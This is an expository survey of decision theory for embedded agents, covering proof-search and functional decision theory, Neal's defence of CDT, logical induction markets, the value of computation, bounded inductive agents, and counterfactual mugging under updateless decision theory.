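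Soares and Fallenstein consider two ways to make updateless decision theory precise. The first is a diagram like the ones used for CDT, with an extra node for the output of the robots' shared algorithm and arrows from that node to both robots' actions. The agent sets the node to "cooperate" and reads off 2, then sets it to "defect" and reads off 1. If the other robot matches the agent's action only 80% of the time, the diagram also needs a source of randomness. Cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, but defecting would be better if the robots matched less than 75% of the time.

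The designer has to draw the diagram, which is harder than drawing a causal one. They must recognise the shared algorithm in the physical parts that run it, even if the other robot's program is in a different language or deliberately scrambled. They also need a rule for how a change in one algorithm's output affects the outputs of others. A program that copies the agent's output obviously changes with it, but it is much less clear what happens to a program that relies on a rough model of the agent, or one whose output merely tends to match the agent's.

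Soares and Fallenstein's second formalism needs no diagram. The agent receives the source code of the world and of itself, a list of actions, and a list of outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it checks whether it can prove in arithmetic that each action leads to that outcome, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. In the robots' case, it finds no proof that either action leads to 3, because the twin always matches it. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates. The agent identifies its copy through the proof, however the programmers wrote it.

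Searching from the best outcome down also solves the five-and-ten problem. The agent first looks for a way to get $10. If it found a proof that taking the $5 led to $10, it would take the $5 and get $5, so consistent arithmetic cannot prove this. It does prove that taking the $10 leads to $10. More generally, the search in effect includes the chicken rule. If arithmetic proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that this action led to the best outcome. The agent would then take that action, contradicting the proof, or take another that provably led to the best outcome.

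But the same algorithm does not cross the troll's bridge. To cross, it would need a proof that crossing is worth 10. Arithmetic could then prove that it crossed, and the two proofs together would prove that arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that consistent arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The agent therefore stays off the bridge, which it can prove is worth 0.

Proof search also requires an oracle that determines whether a proof exists, and it does not cover chance outcomes as defined. The algorithm can also misjudge other programs. Suppose a program always outputs Low, which is worth 1, while Med would be worth 2 and High 3. One can prove in arithmetic that the program never outputs Med, so "if it outputs Med, the outcome is 3" is vacuously true, and the algorithm may report Med as the program's best option. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written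 on it would count as an agent too.

They also describe a game in which being the better predictor is a disadvantage. Two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise neither gets anything. A person who knows only that the opponent predicts very well writes 9. The proof-searching agent predicts this and writes 1.

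Functional decision theory (FDT), from Yudkowsky and Soares, returns to the diagram and uses it to calculate expected utilities:

$$FDT(P, G, x) = \arg\max_a \; E\big(V \mid do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)\big)$$

*P* is the agent's probability distribution, *G* the diagram, *x* what the agent has observed, and *V* the utility of the outcome. Where CDT would set the agent's physical act to *a*, FDT sets the output of the calculation the agent is carrying out to *a*, so both robots' actions change together. The formula appears on both sides of the equation, but this is harmless because the agent needs only a name for the output while it deliberates, not its value.

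Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that could take any logical statement as true and compute, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if some other conjecture were false. Nobody knows how to define one, so they make the diagram an input. A designer can get an FDT agent to cross the troll's bridge by drawing no arrow from the agent's output to the consistency of arithmetic, but the agent then gets the right answer only because the designer already knew it.

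The agent could also ask "what if I used a different decision function?", which sounds less paradoxical. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the function the agent actually uses. To get a useful answer, the agent must imagine that the predictor's model changed too, which brings back the original difficulty.

In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020), Jessica Taylor tries to avoid supposing the impossible. One alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. While a robot deliberates, it does not know its action, so "if I defect, we both get 1" is an ordinary statement that it can prove and use. Once the robot knows that it cooperates, every statement beginning "if I defect" becomes vacuous, but by then it no longer needs them. Proof search works this way. The approach depends on the robot not working out its own action too early.

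Taylor's other alternative is to suppose that the robot had different source code. If the robot had defected, it would have been running a program that defects, which is logically possible. Its twin is a copy, so it would have been running that program too. But many programs defect, so the designer has to specify which one to imagine and what else in the world would have changed along with it.

Demski treats the answers to such questions as subjective, much as Bayesians treat probabilities, so nothing in the world makes one answer correct for an action the agent is certain not to take. For actions that have some chance of happening, the agent's expectations should match its ordinary conditional probabilities, because a bookmaker could exploit any difference. A robot that has always seen its twin match it will expect the twin to defect if it defects. If a proof of *T* need not determine what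 the agent expects from crossing, line 2 of the Troll Bridge argument fails, and the argument can no longer use Löb's theorem. The drawback is that the agent's starting expectations may be bad, and it can correct them only by trying actions it expects to go badly.

| Proposal | What a robot supposes when it considers defecting | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, diagram | The shared algorithm outputs "defect" | The diagram, and a rule for how one algorithm's output affects another's |
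| Soares and Fallenstein, proof search | Whatever arithmetic proves from "I defect" | Full source code, ranked outcomes, and an oracle for proofs |
| FDT | Its own decision function outputs "defect" | A diagram of causal and logical dependence, and probabilities |
| Taylor, no fact of the matter | An open possibility, until it knows its choice | A limit on what it works out about itself before choosing |
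| Taylor, different code | It and its twin run another program | A rule for which program, and for what else changes |
| Demski | Whatever it expects to follow | Starting expectations, and a safe way to correct them |

### Which connections should count

When an FDT agent imagines making a different choice, it keeps the connections that Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence* and drops coincidences and mere statistical links. They illustrate the difference with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and these outputs are subjunctively dependent because both depend on the same sum. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, because neither colour depends on the other.

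Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which a great deal of money depends on the distinction. A trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is always honest and can predict the program perfectly learns whether there is a scandal. She asks the program for $100 million and explains that she sends this request only if either there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse.

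An EDT program that gets the request will pay, because paying implies that there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing implies that there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. It will therefore get the request whenever there is no scandal, so its expected loss is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. A program that refuses loses only $0.6 million on average. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, because neither the program's choice nor the function that produces it affects whether there is a scandal.

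CDT's defenders would ignore logical connections too. A CDT robot also has to imagine an action it will not take, but it changes only the physical act and its effects, so it needs no account of how the rest of mathematics would differ. In Newcomb's problem, a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever she saw. CDT's defenders say that if someone who knew all the facts would give the same advice in every case, the agent should follow it without waiting to hear it.

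Soares and Fallenstein reply that the robot is comparing situations that cannot arise. If both robots run the same program, neither can defect while the other cooperates, yet the argument for defecting relies on that possibility. They also point out that CDT needs a diagram in which the agent's action is a single node. Such a diagram may be hard to draw for an agent made of transistors or spread over several machines.

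### A defence of CDT from concrete cases

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that people disagree about Newcomb's problem because they do not picture how the predictor works. He describes a predictor that could exist today. It sorts people into categories using facts such as birthplace, height and brain volume, then predicts each person's choice from how often earlier people in the same category took one box.

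Such a predictor does not have to be very accurate for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the rest are in a category where 55% do. By randomising some of its predictions, the predictor can be right 77% of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers, far above the 50.05% threshold at which EDT starts to favour taking one box.

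Not every such arrangement is a genuine Newcomb problem. Suppose a philosophy student knows that the predictor asked her only whether she was one, and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. Before choosing, she can infer that the opaque box is empty. Neal requires that nothing a contestant knows, including how her own deliberation is going, change her probability that the prediction is right. He shows that this requirement can be met if contestants do not know their own category, or know little about how people in it choose.

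His main argument uses a simpler, *impersonal* version in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. Suppose people in Toronto learn that either 80% or 20% of them would take one box. The predictor knows which, and fills everyone's opaque box if it is 80% and no one's if it is 20%. A typical Torontonian who takes one box should think it 80% likely that most others would too. Under EDT, one box is therefore worth $800,000 and both boxes $201,000. But the opaque boxes are either all full or all empty, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the usual argument for one-boxing, that one-boxers end up richer, fails here.

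Neal thinks the same reasoning applies when the predictor uses many categories. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading, diet and bowling scores, any of which might help the predictor. Neal thinks a participant who knew which of these facts linked her choice to the prediction would see that she should take both boxes. He argues that since this holds for every possible link, she should also take both boxes when she doesn't know the link. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, rejects this step. Her choice is evidence about the box before she learns the link but not afterwards, so he thinks she faces two different problems. Neal finds it irrational that an EDT agent might pay for information and then do the same thing whatever it learned.

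Neal's conclusion changes for predictors who are almost never wrong. He thinks this accuracy is possible only if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts in detail. Even CDT then recommends taking one box, because the participant might be the simulation. If the predictor follows the majority of three unreliable simulations, the best policy is to take one box with probability about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. Neal takes this as evidence against the idea that the person and the simulations must all make the same choice.

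The one-box result depends on two assumptions. The simulation must be conscious, since otherwise a person who knows she is conscious would know she is not the simulation. It must also care what happens to the real participant. If it doesn't, Neal says, CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

He limits his defence to human beings. He notes that a predictor could copy an AI's exact state, run the copy in the same artificial surroundings and predict the AI perfectly. But he calls this a different problem, and says it is unclear whether the right decision for an AI is the same as for a person. He also defends defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but his two prisoners know little about how the other decides, unlike two robots that know they run the same program.

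### The functional theorists' answer

Yudkowsky and Soares published their theory before Neal's paper, but their test applies to his cases. The test is to consider what a CDT agent would commit to if it could bind itself in advance. It would commit to taking one box before the predictor examines it, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. It would not commit to giving up smoking in the Smoking Lesion, because that would not protect it from cancer. They conclude that this difference matters for the decision, and that an agent should act as it would have committed itself to act.

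By this test, Neal's category predictor resembles the lesion. A participant who bound herself to take one box would still have the same birthplace and brain volume, so the prediction would be the same. An FDT agent would apparently take both boxes too, since statistical correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. If so, Neal's concrete cases count against EDT but do not show that FDT is wrong.

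FDT and CDT can disagree again when the participants are machines. Suppose the predictor sorts robots by software version and records how earlier robots with each version chose. Those choices were outputs of the same function that the present robot is computing, so FDT recommends taking one box. CDT recommends taking both, unless the robot thinks it might be one of those whose choices the predictor is still recording. Neal's predictor must convince people that they face the real problem when they do not in order to collect his data. A robot in that position could have a causal reason to take one box if it cares about later robots.

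CDT faces a harder case when a predictor can read an agent's code without running it. The predictor may be able to prove from a short program's text that the program will take both boxes, and then there is no simulation that the program could mistake for itself. Neal's argument that near-perfect prediction requires simulation concerns human brains and does not apply to such a program. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take it to the city only if she believes it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy. CDT and EDT agents would see no reason to pay once they were in the city, so the driver leaves them behind. An FDT agent would pay, so it gets the ride.

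These cases favour FDT if the designer judges programs by their results and the agent knows which predictions depend on its decision function. That is easy to know in software versions of the cases, because two copies of a program are exactly alike. But people who have read the same books on decision theory may reason partly alike, and FDT gives no rule for how much of their reasoning counts as the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out these dependencies from observation is perhaps the largest open problem in their theory.

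## Deciding before a computation is finished

An agent can rarely finish every relevant calculation before it has to act. The proof-searching agents described above cannot use a partly finished search, because their choice depends only on whether they find a proof. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes this point about FairBot, a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. If FairBot runs out of computing time one step short of a proof, it acts the same way it would have without searching at all.

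A robot with a minute left to decide needs probabilities for facts it has not yet computed. It also needs a way to tell whether another second of computing is worth the time and the heat it produces.

### Why probability theory forbids doubt about pi

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we cannot predict. This may be because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even and we have not had time to work that out. Uncertainty about the digit is *logical uncertainty*, which we could resolve by thought alone, unlike uncertainty about the coin toss.

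Ordinary probability theory has no room for it. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose φ is true. Then "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ" is also true. By the laws of probability, if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*, so

$$P(\varphi) \;\geq\; P(1+1=2) \;=\; 1$$

If φ is false, the same argument applied to "not φ" gives φ a probability of 0. A reasoner who obeys the laws must therefore be certain and correct about the digit before computing anything.

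The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. One remedy is to impose the law only after someone has proved that *A* implies *B*, but this does not settle what the probabilities should be before then. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that making probabilities obey the laws takes computation, so estimates made with limited computing cannot be expected to obey them.

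The usual argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, but an agent would have to know all of mathematics to be safe from every bookmaker who has done a computation it hasn't. Suppose the agent gives φ a probability of 10% and will sell a $1 bet on it for 10 cents. A bookmaker who has already computed the digit can buy the bet if the digit is a 7 and refuse it otherwise.

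*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of an agent choosing between a certain payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Standard Bayesian decision theory recommends computing the digit and betting on it if it is 1, but probably no real machine could compute it. If nobody can predict such digits better than by guessing, the sensible choice is 0.6, but the standard theory gives no reason for choosing it.

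### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction replaces the all-knowing bookmaker with bookmakers who have limited computing power. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market with a share for every statement in a formal language such as arithmetic. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day *n* is the reasoner's probability for the statement on that day, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems as it proves them.

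The bookmakers are *traders*, programs that read the price history each day and output what to buy and sell. A trader must run in *polynomial time*, meaning its computing time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 by then. From that day on, it pays 50 cents for shares that are certainly worth $1, so its profit grows forever. The general definition has to value shares in undecided statements too, so it considers every *world* *w*, an assignment of "true" or "false" to each statement, that fits the theorems published by day *n*. If *V*ₙ(*w*) is the trader's net worth in that world, the trader *exploits* the market when

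$$\inf_{n,w} V_n(w) > -\infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sup_{n,w} V_n(w) = \infty$$

A trader exploits a market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are unlimited. A market is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

A trader can profit without any information about the statements it trades. If φ costs 40 cents and "not φ" costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and receive a guaranteed $1. Each trader can therefore correct one small kind of inconsistency, and the market combines the corrections.

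Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such a market. Each day, it merges a growing list of traders into one firm, with limits on what each may lose, and searches for prices at which the firm can make almost no profit. These prices might not exist if traders could react abruptly. For example, a statement χ might mean "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". A trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it otherwise will trade at every price. The definition therefore requires traders to change their orders continuously as prices change. Such a trader buys less as the price rises until, at some price, it buys nothing, and the market can use that price. Continuity also lets a logical inductor hold accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, which an embedded agent needs to model itself.

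### What the market guarantees, and when

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, and each run takes far longer than the one before. The statement "on input *n*, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down for every *n*. A logical inductor learns to give the *n*th statement a probability close to 1 by day *n*, long before anyone could finish the run. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying underpriced shares in these statements and profit when they were proved. Similarly, if no trader can predict distant digits of pi, the probability the inductor gives to such a digit being a 7 approaches 10%.

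Given unlimited time, the price of every statement converges, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. But there is no guarantee about the prices on any particular day, because changing them on finitely many days does not affect whether a market is a logical inductor. A logical inductor's prices could be absurd for the first million days.

No one can calculate how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could compute, for every statement and every margin, a day after which the price must stay within that margin of $1 if the statement is a theorem. A second program could then test any statement by searching for a proof while checking, for every margin, whether the price is ever too low after the computed day. One of these searches would always succeed, because a theorem has a proof and the price of any other statement settles below $1. The second program would therefore decide which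 statements of arithmetic are theorems, which no program can do.

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a reasoner with logical uncertainty, and show that their algorithm has the first 12. No algorithm can have all 17. For example, one might want a reasoner to approach certainty that every number has some property as it confirms more and more cases. A computable reasoner cannot always do this and also have consistent final beliefs. Logicians are still studying the limits of computable methods, as in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026).

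### Acting on the market's prices

Oesterheld and colleagues report that the obvious way to make an agent from a logical inductor fails. In that design, the agent uses the inductor's prices to calculate the expected utility of each action, given that it takes that action, and then takes the action with the highest value. They attribute the failure to a problem with the actions the agent does not take, which Garrabrant described in 2017.

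Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day, and the early prices imply that taking the $10 bill would bring nothing, so the agent takes the $5. A trader with a more accurate estimate could bet that taking the $10 brings $10, with the bet cancelled if the agent takes the $5. But the agent always takes the $5, so every such bet is cancelled and the trader cannot correct the price.

The agent can go wrong even when the market's prices are almost right. Suppose the market gives a probability of 0.001 to "the agent takes the $10" and 0.0009 to "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing". Both are off by at most 0.001, but dividing the second by the first gives a 90% chance of getting nothing if the agent takes the $10. An unlucky starting price is enough to cause this error, whereas the agent in the earlier version of the problem went wrong because of Löb's theorem.

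The agent can escape this problem by sometimes choosing at random, because the bets then pay out and traders can correct the prices. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that this would work but do not want rationality to require it. Some agents may have no source of randomness independent of their environment.

Benson-Tilsen raises the further worry that an agent might give too much weight to worlds that are impossible but hard to rule out, if the rewards in them would be enormous. He thinks logical inductors might avoid this.

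Even perfect probabilities would not determine which calculation a robot should run next. A logical inductor works through statements whether or not they matter to the decision at hand, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that it does not select which ones to work on.

### What a computation is worth

Economists already had a way to put a price on information when Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the idea to an agent's own thinking in 1991. Their *value of computation* is the expected gain from acting on a computation's result, minus the cost of running it. For a single computation *c*, after which the agent acts, it is

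$$VOC(c) = E\Big[\max_a EU(a \mid \text{result of } c)\Big] - \max_a EU(a) - \text{cost}(c)$$

The first term is the average value of the best action once the agent has the computation's result, and the second is the value of the best action without it. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual stopping rule, which is that the agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value.

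Suppose the delivery robot has all the temperature readings and a model of its processor, which together determine whether it will overheat in the hall, but working out the answer takes a minute. Until then, the robot puts the chance of a shutdown at 0.2, so the hall is worth 8 and the outside route 7. If it runs the calculation, it will find with probability 0.8 that the hall is safe and get 10, and otherwise go outside and get 7. The average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4, a gain of 1.4 over choosing the hall immediately. If the delay reduces the value by 0.5, the net gain is 0.9, so the robot should run the calculation.

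A calculation that cannot change the robot's choice has no value, even if running it used no resources. Suppose a rougher calculation could only move the estimated chance of a shutdown to 0.15 or 0.25. The hall would then score 8.5 or 7.5, and in both cases the robot would drive in.

Time may also be worth more on some days than on others. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) compares four versions of the value of computation, all of which subtract an expected cost from an expected benefit. In one of them, the agent chooses between whole strategies for deciding:

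$$VOC(s) = E[U(s)] - \gamma\,E[T(s)]$$

*U*(*s*) is the utility of the decision that strategy *s* produces, *T*(*s*) is the time it takes, and *γ* is the reward the agent could get elsewhere per unit of time. Suppose a quick rule gives a utility of 8 in one second and a careful calculation gives 9.4 in ten. If *γ* is 0.1, subtracting *γT*(*s*) from *U*(*s*) leaves 8.4 for the careful calculation and 7.9 for the quick rule, so the careful calculation is better. On a busy day, when *γ* is 0.2, the quick rule is better, with 7.8 against 7.4. The agent sees both the result and the time taken after using a strategy, so it can learn the average utility and average time separately.

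### Deciding how long to decide

Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. The agent could ask whether the estimate is worth making, but then it would need to estimate that too, and so on without end. Even the first estimate can take time worth more than the computation would gain. If the robot spends 1 unit's worth of time working out that the heat calculation is worth 0.9, it ends up with 7.9, less than the 8 it would have got by driving straight in.

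*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable. It adds that when the basic reasoner is already good, adding perfect reasoning about reasoning will probably make it do worse, because it can reach the same answer on its own with less computation.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to stop the regress. Herbert Simon's *satisficing* agent thinks until it finds an option that meets a preset standard. If the standard is 7.5, the robot accepts the hall at once. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian grant that work on satisficing is useful for describing how people and organisations behave, but object that it never produced a general account of how an agent should behave.

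Another shortcut is to value the next step of thinking as if the agent had to act straight afterwards. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) calls this the meta-myopic assumption. It can make the agent stop thinking too soon. Suppose the robot can cross the hall only if two doors are open, and each is open with probability 1/2. Crossing is worth 10, finding a door shut is worth 0, and the outside route is worth 7. The robot can work out from a stored timetable whether a door will be open, but each calculation reduces its payoff by 0.1. Learning that one door is open raises the expected value of trying the hall only from 2.5 to 5, so the robot would still go outside, and under the shortcut each calculation has a value of −0.1. But if the robot checks both doors, it has a 1/4 chance of learning that both are open and gaining 3 by crossing the hall, for an expected net gain of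 0.25 × 3 − 0.2 = 0.55.

Despite this flaw, the shortcut has worked in practice. Game-playing and planning programs often use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many possible continuations of each available move. According to *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020), researchers got significant improvements just by using the value of information to decide which first move to examine next. Some of this work simplifies the calculation by treating the payoff of each first move as fixed, although it depends on what the agent does later.

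Russell and Subramanian moved the question of how long to think from the agent to its designer. A program is *boundedly optimal* if it does at least as well as every other program in some limited set, such as those that fit on a given machine. The designer chooses the program with the best overall results, taking into account the time it spends thinking, so the agent needs no rule about when to stop. But such programs are hard to find. Oesterheld and colleagues add that the designer may face the same paradoxes of self-reference that the agent did.

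### The machine that overheats

These methods leave out the effect of thinking on the machine itself, as in Benson-Tilsen's example of a machine whose circuits fail if it thinks too hard. In the earlier robot example, a minute of hard thinking raises the chance of a shutdown in the hall from 0.2 to 0.4. The calculation starts from readings taken before that minute, when the robot is still cool, so it doesn't include the added risk.

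In a fifth of cases, the calculation correctly predicts a shutdown, and the robot goes outside and gets 7. In another fifth, the calculation shows that the hall is safe, but the extra heat shuts the robot down and it gets 0. In the remaining three fifths, the robot gets through and gets 10. The average is 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.4, or 6.9 after subtracting 0.5 for the delay. The robot would have got 8 by driving straight in, so the calculation lowers the average by 1.1, although it seemed to raise it by 0.9.

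A designer who knows about the heat could add a penalty for it, but a fixed penalty won't work because the heat does no harm if the robot then goes outside. *Learning to select computations* (2017) assumes that computations have no external effects, and in the problems it studies, every computation carries the same penalty. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* comes closer to handling heat, because its agent compares acting now with doing nothing for a step while it thinks. That comparison could account for heat if the agent's model of the world included its own processor's temperature, but the robot would have to run the model on that same processor, which would heat it further.

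A boundedly optimal program would handle the heat correctly, because overheating hurts performance, but only if the designer's description of the machine includes the effect. Benson-Tilsen wants the agent itself to choose its computations the way it chooses any other means to its goals. He suspects that deciding which computations to run is just one case of reasoning as a part of the world.

### Agents that test promises

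The value of computation takes the robot's 0.2 as given, and a logical inductor can supply such figures only after an unknown delay. Oesterheld and colleagues' theory uses no probabilities. Its agent faces an endless series of decision problems, each with a finite set of options. In each round the agent picks an option, estimates that option's reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent did not pick, so it needs no logical counterfactuals.

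The agent learns from *hypotheses*, programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for it. It counts as a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions. The first is that its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. If *α*ₜ is its estimate in round *t* and *r*ₜ the reward, then

$$\limsup_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha_t - r_t) \;\leq\; 0$$

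The other condition concerns hypotheses that keep promising more than the agent's own estimate. The agent may go on rejecting such a hypothesis only if it also follows its advice infinitely often and finds that it breaks its promises. If *h*ₜ is the promise and *M* the set of rounds in which the agent tests it, the hypothesis's record

$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \leq T} (r_t - h_t)$$

must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

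This solves the repeated five-and-ten problem. Let the $5 bill be worth 0.5 and the $10 bill 1. If the agent always takes the $5 and estimates 0.5, the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1" predicts a higher reward than the agent's estimate in every round. The agent has to test it, and each test yields a reward of 1. The agent therefore has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis and must raise its estimate to 1. To avoid overestimating, it must then take the $10 almost every time.

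Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance that shrinks over time, though its total grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure 0.6 and a new distant binary digit of pi. One hypothesis recommends the 0.6 and promises 0.6. Another has 1.2 in wealth, recommends the digit and promises 0.9. The second hypothesis wins the first auction and pays 0.9, but the digit is 0, so it has only 0.3 left and loses the next auction to the first hypothesis. It has to save up its allowance before it can win again. Each win then costs it more than 0.6 and returns 0.5 on average, so it wins less and less often. The agent ends up taking the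 sure 0.6 nearly every time, though it never assigns a probability to a digit.

A BRIA needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in time, it could always recommend something else and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it. So a BRIA, like AIXI, is not among its own hypotheses.

### What these agents do when something predicts them

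In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or an option that gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options could not consistently take the better one, because the second option is worth 1 if the agent takes the 0.5 and 0 if it doesn't. A BRIA learns to take the 0.5 almost always, because a hypothesis that predicts a reward of 0.5 for it is always right.

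In Newcomb's problem, BRIAs learn to take one box. With a perfect predictor, a hypothesis that recommends one box and estimates a reward of $1,000,000 (scaled to fit between 0 and 1) is right every time. A hypothesis that recommends both boxes and estimates $1,001,000 yields only $1,000 whenever the agent tests it. Oesterheld and colleagues say that BRIAs generally agree with EDT in problems like this, although BRIAs do not calculate the conditional probabilities that EDT requires. The proof assumes that one-boxing pays off every time the agent does it. This might not hold if the predictor relied only on how often the agent had taken one box in the past.

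Much of the research on learning from repeated choices uses a different standard, low *regret*, which is the difference between what the best alternative would have earned and what the agent earned. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent that always takes one box earns 0.75 but could have had 1 by taking both, so its regret is 0.25. An agent that always takes both has no regret but earns only 0.25, so minimising regret in this problem would mean choosing the policy that earns least.

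Two BRIAs that play the prisoner's dilemma against each other can learn to cooperate, even though each considers only the current round. But they won't necessarily do so. With the payoffs used for the two robots above, a player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both players more than 1. They might cooperate in 99% of rounds or in 1%, depending on how each was built.

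A BRIA also has to keep testing hypotheses that promise more reward than it expects, and the criterion makes no exception for a hypothesis that recommends driving into the furnace hall. The guarantees assume endless rounds, so they do not help a robot that a single test destroys. A BRIA also aims only for the highest reward in the current round, so it could overheat its processor to make a better choice today and ignore the damage to tomorrow's delivery.

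## Checking whether the agent would keep its own decision rule

A robot that can edit its own software could replace the decision rule its designers gave it. The test for reflective consistency is to offer the robot a different rule, with no penalty for switching, and let it judge the offer by its current rule. The robot fails if it switches because it expects to do better with the new rule.

A designer can make any agent pass this test by penalizing it for rewriting itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) argues that such penalties are unnecessary and would discourage useful changes, such as switching to a faster program that behaves the same way.

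### Counterfactual mugging

The standard test case is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov published in 2009. A predictor who is always right tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks the agent for $100. On heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if it would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent knows all of this.

Before the toss, an agent that pays has an expected gain of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and an agent that refuses has an expected gain of $0. After the coin lands tails, an agent that updates on this gives heads a probability of zero, so it values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0. CDT and EDT agents therefore both refuse, although before the toss both would have accepted an offer to be rewritten as agents that pay.

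This agent can refuse to pay without breaking a plan. Philosophers call a chooser *sophisticated* if it predicts its own later choices and plans around them. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will refuse on tails, so it never plans to pay, and its plans and actions always agree. In the discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, an essay by Martín Soto, Wei Dai points out that this agent would still accept a rewrite before the toss. Keeping to one's plans is therefore a weaker property than reflective consistency. Another participant connects Dai's point to academic work on *self-recommending* theories. A theory is self-recommending if someone using it to choose a decision theory is permitted to choose that same theory.

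### What CDT would turn itself into

Suppose that at noon a CDT robot is offered the chance to change its decision rule, and it knows that it will face Newcomb's problem at six. If the predictor is going to scan its software at one o'clock, the robot rewrites itself to take one box, because the rewrite will cause the predictor to fill the opaque box. CDT therefore fails the test, since the robot doesn't keep its own decision rule.

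If the predictor scanned the software at eleven, the rewrite comes too late to change what is in the box, so by CDT's reasoning the robot should still take both boxes. Its new program will therefore take one box if the prediction depends on the robot's software after noon, and both boxes otherwise. It will usually earn about a million dollars from a predictor who scans at one o'clock, but only $1,000 from an equally good predictor who scanned at eleven.

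The new program may well be stable, because CDT gives it no reason to remove an exception that covers only past predictions. But its behaviour still depends on when the robot received the offer. An identical robot that got the offer at ten would take one box in both cases. Benson-Tilsen thought this kind of technical stability was easy to achieve, and distinguished it from a natural rule that is stable.

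*Pitfalls of building UDT agents* describes the usual argument from such cases. If an agent would rewrite itself to act like an updateless agent from then on, its designers should have made it updateless from the start. The argument is convincing for a designer who cares about predictions made at any time, but less convincing as an objection to CDT on CDT's own terms, since the robot at noon would not choose to become fully updateless.

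### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. Informally, the agent asks which response it would have wanted to commit to, had it considered in advance that it might end up in this situation. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the original version, now called UDT 1.0, as

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a} \; E_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big)$$

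Here *o* is what the agent has observed, *a* is an action available to it, *u* is utility, and *π\** is the agent's name for its own policy. The expectation uses the prior *p*, which the agent does not update on *o*. The agent uses the observation only to identify which entry in its policy it is filling in.

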